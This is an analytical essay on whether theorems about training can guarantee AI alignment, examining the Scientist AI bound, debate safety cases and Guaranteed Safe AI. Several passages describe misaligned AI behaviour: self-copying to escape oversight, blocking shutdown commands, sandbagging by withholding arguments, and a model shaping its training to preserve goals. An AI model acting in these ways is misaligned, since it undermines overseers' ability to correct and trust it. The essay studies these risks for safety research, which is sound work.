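
The possible values of the loss are divided into bands of equal width. Before training, the network's parameters are random, and some share of the random networks in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares.

Training can change the shares. C_bad is a number such that, at every training step and in every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times what it was in that band at the start. The theorem, number 5.26 in the paper, states that at every training step

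Pr[Q is dangerous] ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The probability is over the random choices in training, with the dataset, H and A_safe fixed.

The proof sums over bands. The network is always in exactly one band, so the probability that it is dangerous is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that it is in the band times the band's dangerous share. Each dangerous share is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad · R_shell. Since the band probabilities add up to 1, the sum is also at most C_bad · R_shell.

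The following invented numbers show how it works for a single training step.

| Band | Dangerous share at the start | Dangerous share after training | Chance that the trained network is in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10% |
| Medium loss | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 30% |
| Low loss | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 60% |

R_shell is 10⁻⁹, the initial dangerous share in the middle band, which is the largest of the three. Training multiplies the dangerous share by 1, 20 and 1,000 in the three bands, so C_bad is 10³. By the theorem, the probability of a dangerous network is at most 10³ · 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶. The actual probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is higher because it combines the largest initial share with the largest increase, which occur in different bands.

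The limit applies to each step separately. If a developer saves 100 versions during training, the limit on the chance that any of them is dangerous is 10⁻⁴. The limit for each step doesn't improve as training continues, since the same two constants cover every step.

### A finite constant is not enough

The theorem formally requires only that some finite C_bad exists and that any set of networks with probability zero at the start still has probability zero after training. If there are finitely many bands, the second condition guarantees the first. Under the second condition, a share that starts at zero stays at zero. Training can multiply a positive share s by at most 1/s, because no share can exceed 1. So 1 divided by the smallest positive starting share across the bands is a valid C_bad.

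In the table, that value is 10¹², so the theorem's limit becomes 10¹² · 10⁻⁹ = 1,000, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. The same method always gives a limit of at least 1, because R_shell can't be smaller than the smallest positive share.

The theorem would hold even for a training program that rewarded networks for causing harm. If that program made every network in the middle band dangerous, C_bad would be at least 10⁹ and the limit at least 1. The theorem rules out nothing until somebody shows that both constants are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

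Counting failures would not establish the bound either. As with the Seldonian safety test, showing that the chance of failure is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and here each trial is a complete training run. The argument that the constants are small therefore has to come from theory.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that require many errors, or very large ones. For example, suppose the Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who started out healthy. Harming each user might take 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly passes, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

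*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same argument with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, because the same parameters produce all the answers. A network trained only to predict the moves of strong Go players will consistently choose good moves, although nobody rewarded it for winning. Similarly, a network that has learned a mistaken rule, such as "conversations with chatbots don't harm people", will make all 10,000 errors. If one network in a thousand has learned this rule, at least one in a thousand is dangerous, however many errors the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

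They also argue that such a broad error would raise the loss and so move the network into a different band. But the increase may be tiny. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training queries, and one in 10,000 of those concerns chatbots. Getting all of these wrong, with a loss of 5 on each, would raise the network's average loss by only 0.000005. Moving to another band also doesn't help if that band has a large dangerous share, because R_shell is the maximum over all bands.

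This causes a problem at the start of training. A network that has learned nothing gives about the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out. The guardrail uses only the difference between these two probabilities, so it lets every reply through if α is clearly above zero. If the chatbot would cause the harm without a guardrail, nearly all untrained networks are dangerous. R_shell is then close to 1, and the theorem provides no information about any later step.

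Bengio and colleagues suggest that initial predictions near even odds make networks err on the side of caution. That would be true if their guardrail blocked replies when the predicted level of harm was high, but it responds to increases in that level.

### A sharper bound for each band

An appendix to the paper contains a version of the theorem that avoids this problem. It weights each band by the chance that training is in it, so bands that training has left no longer count. In band B, it limits the dangerous share to

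exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

The term dΨ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is under a neutral, roughly uniform distribution over the band. N is the number of harmful patterns, K_μ accounts for the difference between the neutral distribution and the random initialisation, and K accounts for the effect of training.

The paper works out dΨ for an idealised case. It treats the differences between Q and Pₙ as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible query, and assumes that all directions are equally likely. If d is a million and 100 of the dimensions matter for harm, those 100 contain on average 0.01% of the arrow's squared length. The next table shows the limit on the share of networks that have at least a given amount of squared length in those dimensions.

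| Share of squared error needed for harm | Limit on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶¹ |
| 0.02% | about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01% or less | none |

High dimension alone therefore doesn't make danger rare. The result depends on how strongly a network's errors must concentrate on the harmful queries to be dangerous, and nobody has measured this. When a network makes large errors overall, a small fraction of them may be enough to cause harm.

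Real networks also don't err equally in all directions. Bengio and colleagues note that dΨ could be much smaller if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Errors on rare queries, such as those about chatbots, seem likely to lie in those directions.

### Low-loss networks are unusual at the start

The same paper argues that a randomly initialised network would be very unlikely to achieve a complex harmful goal. That is true of typical random networks, but the theorem also depends on what fraction of low-loss random networks are dangerous. Low-loss networks are so rare that nobody could find enough of them by random sampling to estimate this fraction. For example, a network that guesses at random answers all 1,000 of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

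A network with a low loss must already contain a good model of the world, including how people deceive one another, so it might need only a small change to become dangerous. Suppose that every extra bit in a network's description halves its probability at initialisation, and that a rule for understating one kind of harm takes 20 bits. Each safe low-loss network would then have a dangerous counterpart about a millionth as likely. The dangerous share would be around 10⁻⁶, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If training then multiplied that share by a thousand, the risk would be one in a thousand.

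The size of R_shell therefore depends on how much longer the description of a dangerous network must be than that of a safe one with the same loss. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about a similar question for the cautious imitator, and the paper does not answer this one for any specific harm.

### Consequence-invariance

The argument that C_bad is small depends on a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Informally, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. If this condition holds, there is no direct reason for training to favour dangerous networks over others with the same loss.

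The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities. For example, an allowed relabelling might swap heads and tails for a future coin toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a query and to its relabelled version. Pₙ has this property because it depends only on the prior and on past data, and an allowed relabelling changes neither. A network that gives the same answer to every query also has this property.

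The paper's main example is a random walk, in which a marker moves along the whole numbers one step at a time. The system forecasts the probability that the next step goes right. The marker then goes right with that probability, or with probability ¼ if the forecast is lower than ¼ and ¾ if it is higher than ¾. Any forecast from ¼ to ¾ therefore makes itself correct.

A network could use this freedom to steer the marker. Suppose it forecasts ¾ whenever the marker is left of 5 and ¼ whenever it is right of 5. These forecasts drive the marker towards 5, but no test of accuracy would reveal a problem because they are perfectly accurate.

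Consequence-invariance rules this network out. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

An invariant network that forecasts ¾ at position 3 must forecast ¼ at position −3. The steering network forecasts ¾ at both positions, so it is not invariant. Every invariant network must forecast ½ at position 0.

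Bengio and colleagues point out several exceptions:

- The rule doesn't prevent steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A network that forecasts ¾ to the left of 0 and ¼ to the right satisfies the equation.
- The protection depends on how many equally likely alternatives an event has that the system's queries can describe. The paper does not analyse how many there are in realistic cases.
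- The result depends on the prior for the system's own forecasts. In the example, all forecasts are equally likely in advance. If the prior were certain of one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts, those forecasts would count as invariant.
- If the past already determines something about the future, no allowed relabelling changes it, and the rule has no effect there.

The second exception may matter most outside toy examples. One of the paper's harmful events is the system escaping human oversight, for example by copying itself to another server. It is hard to think of an equally likely mirror image of that event.

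The definition for training is also weaker than the one for a single network, because it requires only that training treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike, not that every trained network be invariant. In the random walk, training would satisfy the definition even if half of all runs returned a network that steers towards 5, as long as the other half returned one that steers towards −5.

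The proof of the main theorem doesn't use consequence-invariance. The sharper version lists it as a condition, but the proof relies instead on the assumption that training favours some networks over others only through certain visible features, such as the size of their gradients. Consequence-invariance removes one obvious reason for C_bad to be large, but it doesn't give a number for C_bad.

### Which networks gradient descent finds

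Even with no signal about consequences, training could favour dangerous networks by accident. C_bad would be close to 1 if training returned the networks in each band in proportion to their initial probabilities.

Some experiments suggest that this is roughly what happens. In 2020, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis measured how often gradient descent produces a network that labels the test examples in a particular way. They compared this with an estimate of how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same labels, and found that the two were strongly correlated for several types of network and dataset. This supports the idea that a trained network's behaviour depends largely on its architecture and initialisation, and less on the details of the optimiser.

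In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found a clearer influence of the optimiser when they compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same small datasets perfectly. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones' performance on new data, which Peleg and Hein attributed to gradient descent itself. Making the networks deeper hurt both kinds in similar ways, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

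Neither result comes close to measuring C_bad. These experiments can detect only behaviour that occurs fairly often, while the theorem concerns networks that might make up a billionth of a band. Gradient descent could make a few rare kinds of network a million times more common, and the overall correlation could still be strong. The networks tested were also classifiers far smaller than a useful Scientist AI would be.

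The sharper bound replaces C_bad with e^K, the largest factor by which knowing a network's visible features could raise the probability that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow with the number of errors a harm requires, not with the much larger number of possible queries, but they offer no proof. K also depends heavily on the choice of features. If the features are detailed enough to identify a single network, some value of them identifies a dangerous network with certainty. The factor e^K, which allows for the effect of training, then completely cancels the rarity of dangerous networks.

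They propose a test that avoids this worst case. Researchers could take networks with similar losses, choose a measurable stand-in for danger, and check whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimiser predict it. If they do, training may be able to concentrate on dangerous networks.

### Networks that develop goals of their own

A network trained only to predict might contain an inner optimiser, a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that the post's examples assume an existing agent that has been told to predict, whereas ordinary training fits a model to past observations and then extrapolates. The reply is that the model with the best fit may well be an agent, because goal-directed reasoning works in more situations than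 rules of thumb.

If that is right, training would favour goal-directed networks because they predict well, even though it doesn't reward their effects on the world. All networks within one band have almost the same loss, so better prediction can't explain a difference there. But dangerous networks might be common among low-loss networks, which would make R_shell large, or gradient descent might reach them more easily, which would make C_bad large.

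Bengio and colleagues answer that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that a harmful plan needs a coordinated pattern of deviations from Pₙ, whether an inner optimiser or ordinary inaccuracy causes them, and they expect such patterns to be rare in every band. But they are assuming the point in dispute, because an inner optimiser would make coordinated errors common.

Their other reply is that the Explainer can state the reasons for a prediction as sentences, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each sentence. A goal that the network can put into words should therefore show up in these explanations, and a chain of reasons that doesn't support its conclusion raises the loss. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that never reach the explanations. Getting a model to reveal everything it knows is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and they claim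 only a partial solution.

The explanations also help only if their words keep their ordinary meaning. When asked after the 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift during training. He had arguments against this happening but could not rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of words with an ordinary language model's.

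### What remains open

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its bound is the same at every level of loss. Support for the claim comes from the separate argument that the Predictor approaches Pₙ with unlimited training.

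Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm from their analysis:

- People may deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.
- The Predictor may make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- Somebody may have chosen the prior or the dataset so that even Pₙ leads to harm.
- Attackers may design queries that exploit the Predictor's weaknesses.
- An agent built on top of the Predictor may be unsafe, and so may a group of Predictors that interact.

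The fifth exclusion affects the main use LawZero plans for the Predictor, which is checking the actions of other AI systems. A capable agent could search for actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Even uncoordinated errors could then be dangerous, because the agent would coordinate them by choosing which ones to exploit.

The paper suggests that researchers look for dangerous networks among trained Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that the product of the two constants is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten text. This would test accuracy and honesty with less compute, but it could not test the argument about random initialisation, because a language model has already learned to imitate people who pursue goals.

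In late July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November, said researchers were still building the system. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of R_shell or C_bad, even for a small network.

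## How far these theorems are from alignment

The theorem about Scientist AI limits the chance of one kind of harm, which the designers choose in advance. Alignment researchers usually want more general properties. They want a network to be honest, to have no goals that its developers didn't intend, to accept correction, and to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. To prove that a training procedure gives a network one of these properties, somebody must first write the property as a formula φ that is true or false of the parameters A(S, r).

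### Four properties as formulas

Honesty looks the easiest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, define it as giving correct answers. For questions from a fixed source, φ(θ) could be

Pr[the network with parameters θ answers correctly] ≥ 1 − ε.

This has the form of a PAC guarantee, and the bounds for reasoning models already prove similar statements where a program can check the answers. The attempt fails on questions where people can't tell which answers are correct, which are the questions for which they would most like an honest AI. Correctness also differs from honesty, because a network can repeat a falsehood it has learned without lying, or dishonestly select true statements to mislead its reader. A better formula would compare the network's answers with its beliefs, but nobody knows how to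 compute beliefs from θ.

Goals are harder to formalise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer, since every system perfectly maximises the objective "do exactly what this system does". So φ(θ) would have to be something like "the computation θ performs contains no search guided by an unintended objective". Nobody has a test for whether a network with billions of weights contains a search. The paper also leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent goal.

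"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" introduced the term inner alignment for the problem of making the objective a network pursues match the one its training rewards. Outer alignment is the problem of making the rewarded objective match what the developers want. A proof that training reaches a low loss solves neither problem.

Part of accepting correction is easy to write down: whenever the input contains an authorised stop command, the network stops. Designers can guarantee this for every θ with a final layer that overrides the output. But a system that keeps people from sending the command also satisfies the formula. One could add the condition

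Pr[the command arrives, if the system acts] ≥ Pr[the command arrives, if it does nothing].

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, lists comparisons with doing nothing among the specifications the programme's tools should handle. One such specification could require that a network not make a shutdown command less likely than if it did nothing. However, these probabilities depend on the people and machines around the network, so θ alone doesn't determine them. The condition would also forbid a system from repairing a fault for which people would have shut it down, even though that is what they wanted, because the repair makes the command less likely.

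For behaviour when unobserved, Santos-Grueiro supplies useful notation. Let π(a | h, z) be the probability that the network takes action a after the interaction h, when it also has a signal z that may reveal whether it is being evaluated. Then φ could require that

π(a | h, z) = π(a | h, z′) for all a, h, z and z′.

If z were a separate input, designers could disconnect it. In practice the signal is part of h, for example in the wording of a prompt, so the formula has to specify which differences between interactions should not matter. A command to delete every file should get a different response in an empty test folder than on a hospital's server. Even developers can struggle to tell whether a model has classified a scenario as training. OpenAI reports that this happened in some scenarios by the end of one reinforcement learning run because the model's reasoning had become so elaborate.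 The formula also permits a network that behaves equally badly in both situations.

The table shows which alignment property each kind of guarantee comes closest to.

| Kind of guarantee | What it quantifies over | Main assumption | Largest system covered | Nearest alignment property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked PAC theorem | Every data source, most datasets | Some model in the class makes no errors | Decision stumps | Honesty, as correct answers on average |
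| Error bound from description length | Every model in a class, most datasets | New inputs come from the same source | LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters at 2 bits each | Honesty, as correct answers on average |
| Certified training, then verification | Small changes to one input of one network | Relevant changes are small | Seven-layer image classifiers | Same behaviour in slightly different situations |
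| 1-Lipschitz design | Every run and every input | Relevant changes are small | Image classifiers, 1–2 billion parameters | Same behaviour in slightly different situations |
| Intervals around the parameters | Datasets near one dataset, one seed | A known limit on the changes | Small networks, or the last layers of a network | No behaviour planted by an attacker |
| Differential privacy | Every pair of neighbouring datasets | Correct clipping, sampling and noise | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | No goal that comes from a few examples |
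| Final safety test | Every data source and optimiser | The test measures the right thing | Language models, up to 3 billion parameters | Any property that people can measure |
| Equivalence of training plans | Every batch and every setting of the weights | The single-device version is right | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | None |
| Cautious imitation | Every environment, every demonstrator on a list | The demonstrator is on the list | A simulated travel agent | No unintended goals |
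| Scientist AI theorem | Random choices in training, at every step | Two unmeasured constants are small | None | No unintended goals |

The guarantee that covers the largest system is unrelated to alignment, and neither theorem aimed at unintended goals covers a trained network of useful size. Proofs scale well when they don't depend on what the network has learned. For example, equivalence of training plans holds for any weights, and differential privacy holds for any gradients once the program has clipped them. Whether a network has unintended goals, however, depends on what it has learned.

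### Choosing the target

Defining even a narrow property can require a decision that mathematics can't settle. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of researchers who removed gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". People can't tell from the numbers alone which link is a stereotype, so they had to decide, and others might have decided differently.

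A theorem also fixes φ before training, so φ can stop matching people's values when those values change. Großmann points out that AI systems may themselves change them. For example, widespread contact with AI could make people more willing to let it act on its own.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with a fixed list of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that someone must then define a fair process. For the worst outcomes, disagreement about values seems a smaller obstacle. Few people would dispute that an AI research assistant shouldn't falsify its results, and the difficulty is defining "falsify" for a program.

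### Averages and rare disasters

Buhl and colleagues show when a bound on average error is enough for safety. Suppose that a single decision can cost at most ρ, that developers retrain the system after every k decisions, and that it makes T decisions in all. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to

ρ · k · √T.

For k = 100 and a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound is 100,000 · ρ, which allows the equivalent of 100,000 worst-case decisions. A company can tolerate that if each one takes a minute of somebody's time, but the bound is useless if a single decision can release a pathogen.

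They therefore restrict their argument to "low-stakes" settings. In their example, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns a written report, after which the data centre is reset. They also make the worst-case assumption that a hostile system chooses the remaining errors to do as much combined damage as possible.

High-stakes uses require a bound on the worst case or an extremely small failure rate, and establishing such a rate by testing soon takes an impractical number of test cases. Großmann adds that a rare failure may not stay isolated if systems can copy themselves.

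### A model that changes its surroundings

Nearly all the bounds on error assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes how deploying a system can itself break this assumption. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a serious failure. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the million miles would then be evidence about traffic conditions that no longer hold.

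In predictive policing, the effect can reinforce itself. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. If the first recorded crime is in district A, the patrol goes to A, where it records more crimes, and never visits B. Every record is accurate, and a program that predicts tomorrow's records from today's would have a low error. According to Großmann, a 2018 study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues found such runaway feedback loops even when the crime recorded in the places police visited reflected the true rate there.

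A theorem could allow for this if it assumed some limit on how strongly the surroundings react. One might estimate such a limit for the policing program, but nobody knows how to do so for an AI system that millions of people talk to. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers simply to assume that the inputs will shift.

### Networks that fit the same data

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner alignment problem with an agent trained to find the door in a maze. All the training mazes have red doors, so the agent earns the same reward in them whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective skilfully finds the furniture.

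Because the two agents fit the training data equally well, a theorem can show that training favours the first only by using some other fact about training, such as which of two equally good solutions it tends to reach.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory addresses this question for Bayesian learners. Suppose that one solution's loss rises as a² when a parameter moves a distance a from its best value, while another's rises as b⁴ when its parameter moves a distance b. To keep the loss below 0.0001, a must stay within 0.01, but b can go up to 0.1. The second solution occupies ten times as much of the parameter space, so a Bayesian learner gives it more probability. The ratio of the two probabilities grows like n^(1/4) with the number of examples n, which means it doubles when the data increase sixteenfold.

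Researchers are studying how training data shape the structure that forms inside a network. If they succeed, developers might be able to choose data that lead to the intended solution. Dalrymple and colleagues count Watanabe's work among the theories that could one day justify extrapolating from tests to new kinds of input. But the theorems describe Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only partly resembles. The solution with more room in parameter space may also be the wrong one. For example, "reach something red" could easily be simpler to represent than "reach a door".

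### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the network's actions determine which data it learns from next, so the examples aren't independent draws from one source. Consider an agent with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that pays 10 half the time. If its first try on the second machine pays nothing and it never goes back, it will never learn that the second machine is better, however much data it collects. The bound for reasoning models avoids this problem because it covers the finished model's accuracy on problems drawn independently of anything the model did. Few tasks for AI agents consist of problems that are independent of the agent's earlier actions.

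Recent research tries to describe this process mathematically. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a fixed set of possible answers, it gives the change in how often a trait appears as

covariance(trait, growth factor),

where the trait is 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest, and the growth factor is the number by which training multiplies an answer's probability.

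Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If one training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%, although nothing rewarded flattery. In the paper's simulations, the equation tracked such changes very closely.

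*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research et al., 2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers find the cause of a bad trait. But the Price equation needs the growth factors, which are known only after the training step, so it can explain a past run but can't guarantee anything about the next one.

The problem gets harder if the model takes its own training into account. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported on transcripts from Apollo Research's standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Occasionally the model reasoned that training might reinforce its current actions and so shape later models, and it factored this into its decisions. Nobody had prompted it to, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.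 It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same kind of reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

The transcripts show how the model reasons, but they don't show that this reasoning changed any later model. A theorem about training would still have to cover the case they describe, in which the data depend on the model's expectations about the next update. A proof that takes the data as given doesn't apply to that case. The theorem would have to hold however the current network chooses its actions, including when it bases them on an accurate prediction of what training will do with them. Some regret bounds hold even when an adversary picks every example, but they compare the learner with its alternatives on the data that arrived, not on the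 data that different behaviour would have produced. The theorem would also have to cover every stage of the run, since a tendency that appears halfway through can influence the rest.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove safety without determining what training does. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to a dose, and the specification might limit the probability that it falls dangerously low.

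They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence and compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

Großmann objects that such a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and that an accurate one is a lot to assume in an open, changing environment. The definition is indeed demanding, since the world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be deliberately pessimistic and to include several rival models, as infra-Bayesianism does. This works for an insulin pump, but for a general assistant, a model pessimistic enough to be safe might rule out nearly every action.

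Dalrymple put the idea into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme began with a plan published in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that requires mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

The programme has since changed course. It cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into software tools for proofs. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.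 According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, and has dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems.

These reasons don't suggest that the original idea failed technically, but it never got a full trial. The new aim avoids the problem of training altogether. If a proof shows that a firewall blocks every forbidden connection, it doesn't matter which AI wrote the firewall or what goals that AI had. This approach doesn't work for advice or a research plan, because nobody can write the specification.

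### A safety case that needs a theorem about training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent trained by debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards it. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
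2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim is about what training achieves. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that a suitable pair of networks exists, and they would accept levelling-off rewards as evidence that training has converged. But rewards could also level off if training had converged on the wrong networks. For example, a debater that wins 60% of the time with every argument it has tried may never have tried one that would win 80%.

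This could happen by accident or because the model avoids certain arguments so that training won't reinforce them. To rule it out, the safety case needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. In the notation of procedure guarantees, it would be

(highest reward any reachable policy could earn) − (reward of A(S, r)) ≤ η

for some small η. An attraction of this formula is that it doesn't mention goals or deception. But nobody knows how to establish it. One proposal is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Such a test checks one run instead of proving something about all runs, and it assumes that the debater still in training explores properly. Buhl and colleagues also suggest using singular learning theory to look for training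 data that would have an outsized effect on reward.

The second claim also has gaps. People can't check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers an imaginary debate would reach if it followed up every possible argument. They have to assume that this debate would usually arrive at the truth, and they say that no one can yet make a strong case for safety this way.

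*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from March 2026, raises a different objection to such work, which is that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case guides a system through its whole life. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most, because its requirements would affect how developers train the system and what they do after release.

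### Is alignment solvable?

Some researchers doubt that better theorems will close the gap to alignment. In addition to the argument from Rice's theorem, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need its own auditor, and so on forever. This assumes that an auditor has to be as capable as the system it audits. A proof checker can be less capable, because the AI can do the hard work of finding the proof. The regress does apply to supervisors that judge behaviour without proofs, as most AI supervisors do today.

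In November 2026, Großmann argued more broadly that alignment is ill-defined, that it can't be solved in general even for a fixed target, and that solving it wouldn't be enough. For the second claim, he cites results showing that verification is hard. One is that checking even simple properties of a certain kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it provably harder than any problem in NP. Filters don't avoid the problem, since Sarah Ball and colleagues have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training on examples or principles doesn't avoid it either, because examples and principles only approximate what people want, and a model can comply in training and act differently later.

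Großmann accepts that the hardness results concern the worst case, but considers the worst case appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That is right for a method meant to certify any AI system. But like Rice's theorem, the hardness results don't rule out a proof about one training procedure that a developer has designed to make its properties provable. None of the theorems in the table supplies such a procedure for a broadly useful system, so the dispute is about how useful a system can be before such proofs become impossible. Großmann allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

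His third claim would hold even if someone proved a strong theorem about A(S, r), because a property of one network need not carry over to a group. In one experiment he cites, teams of agents built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles were better at reaching business goals than single agents but followed the principles less well. He concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were fully aligned. Another reply is that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify the catastrophes in advance. People can identify some of them, such as an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control, and a proof that training almost never produces such a system would be valuable even if it did not address slower changes to society.
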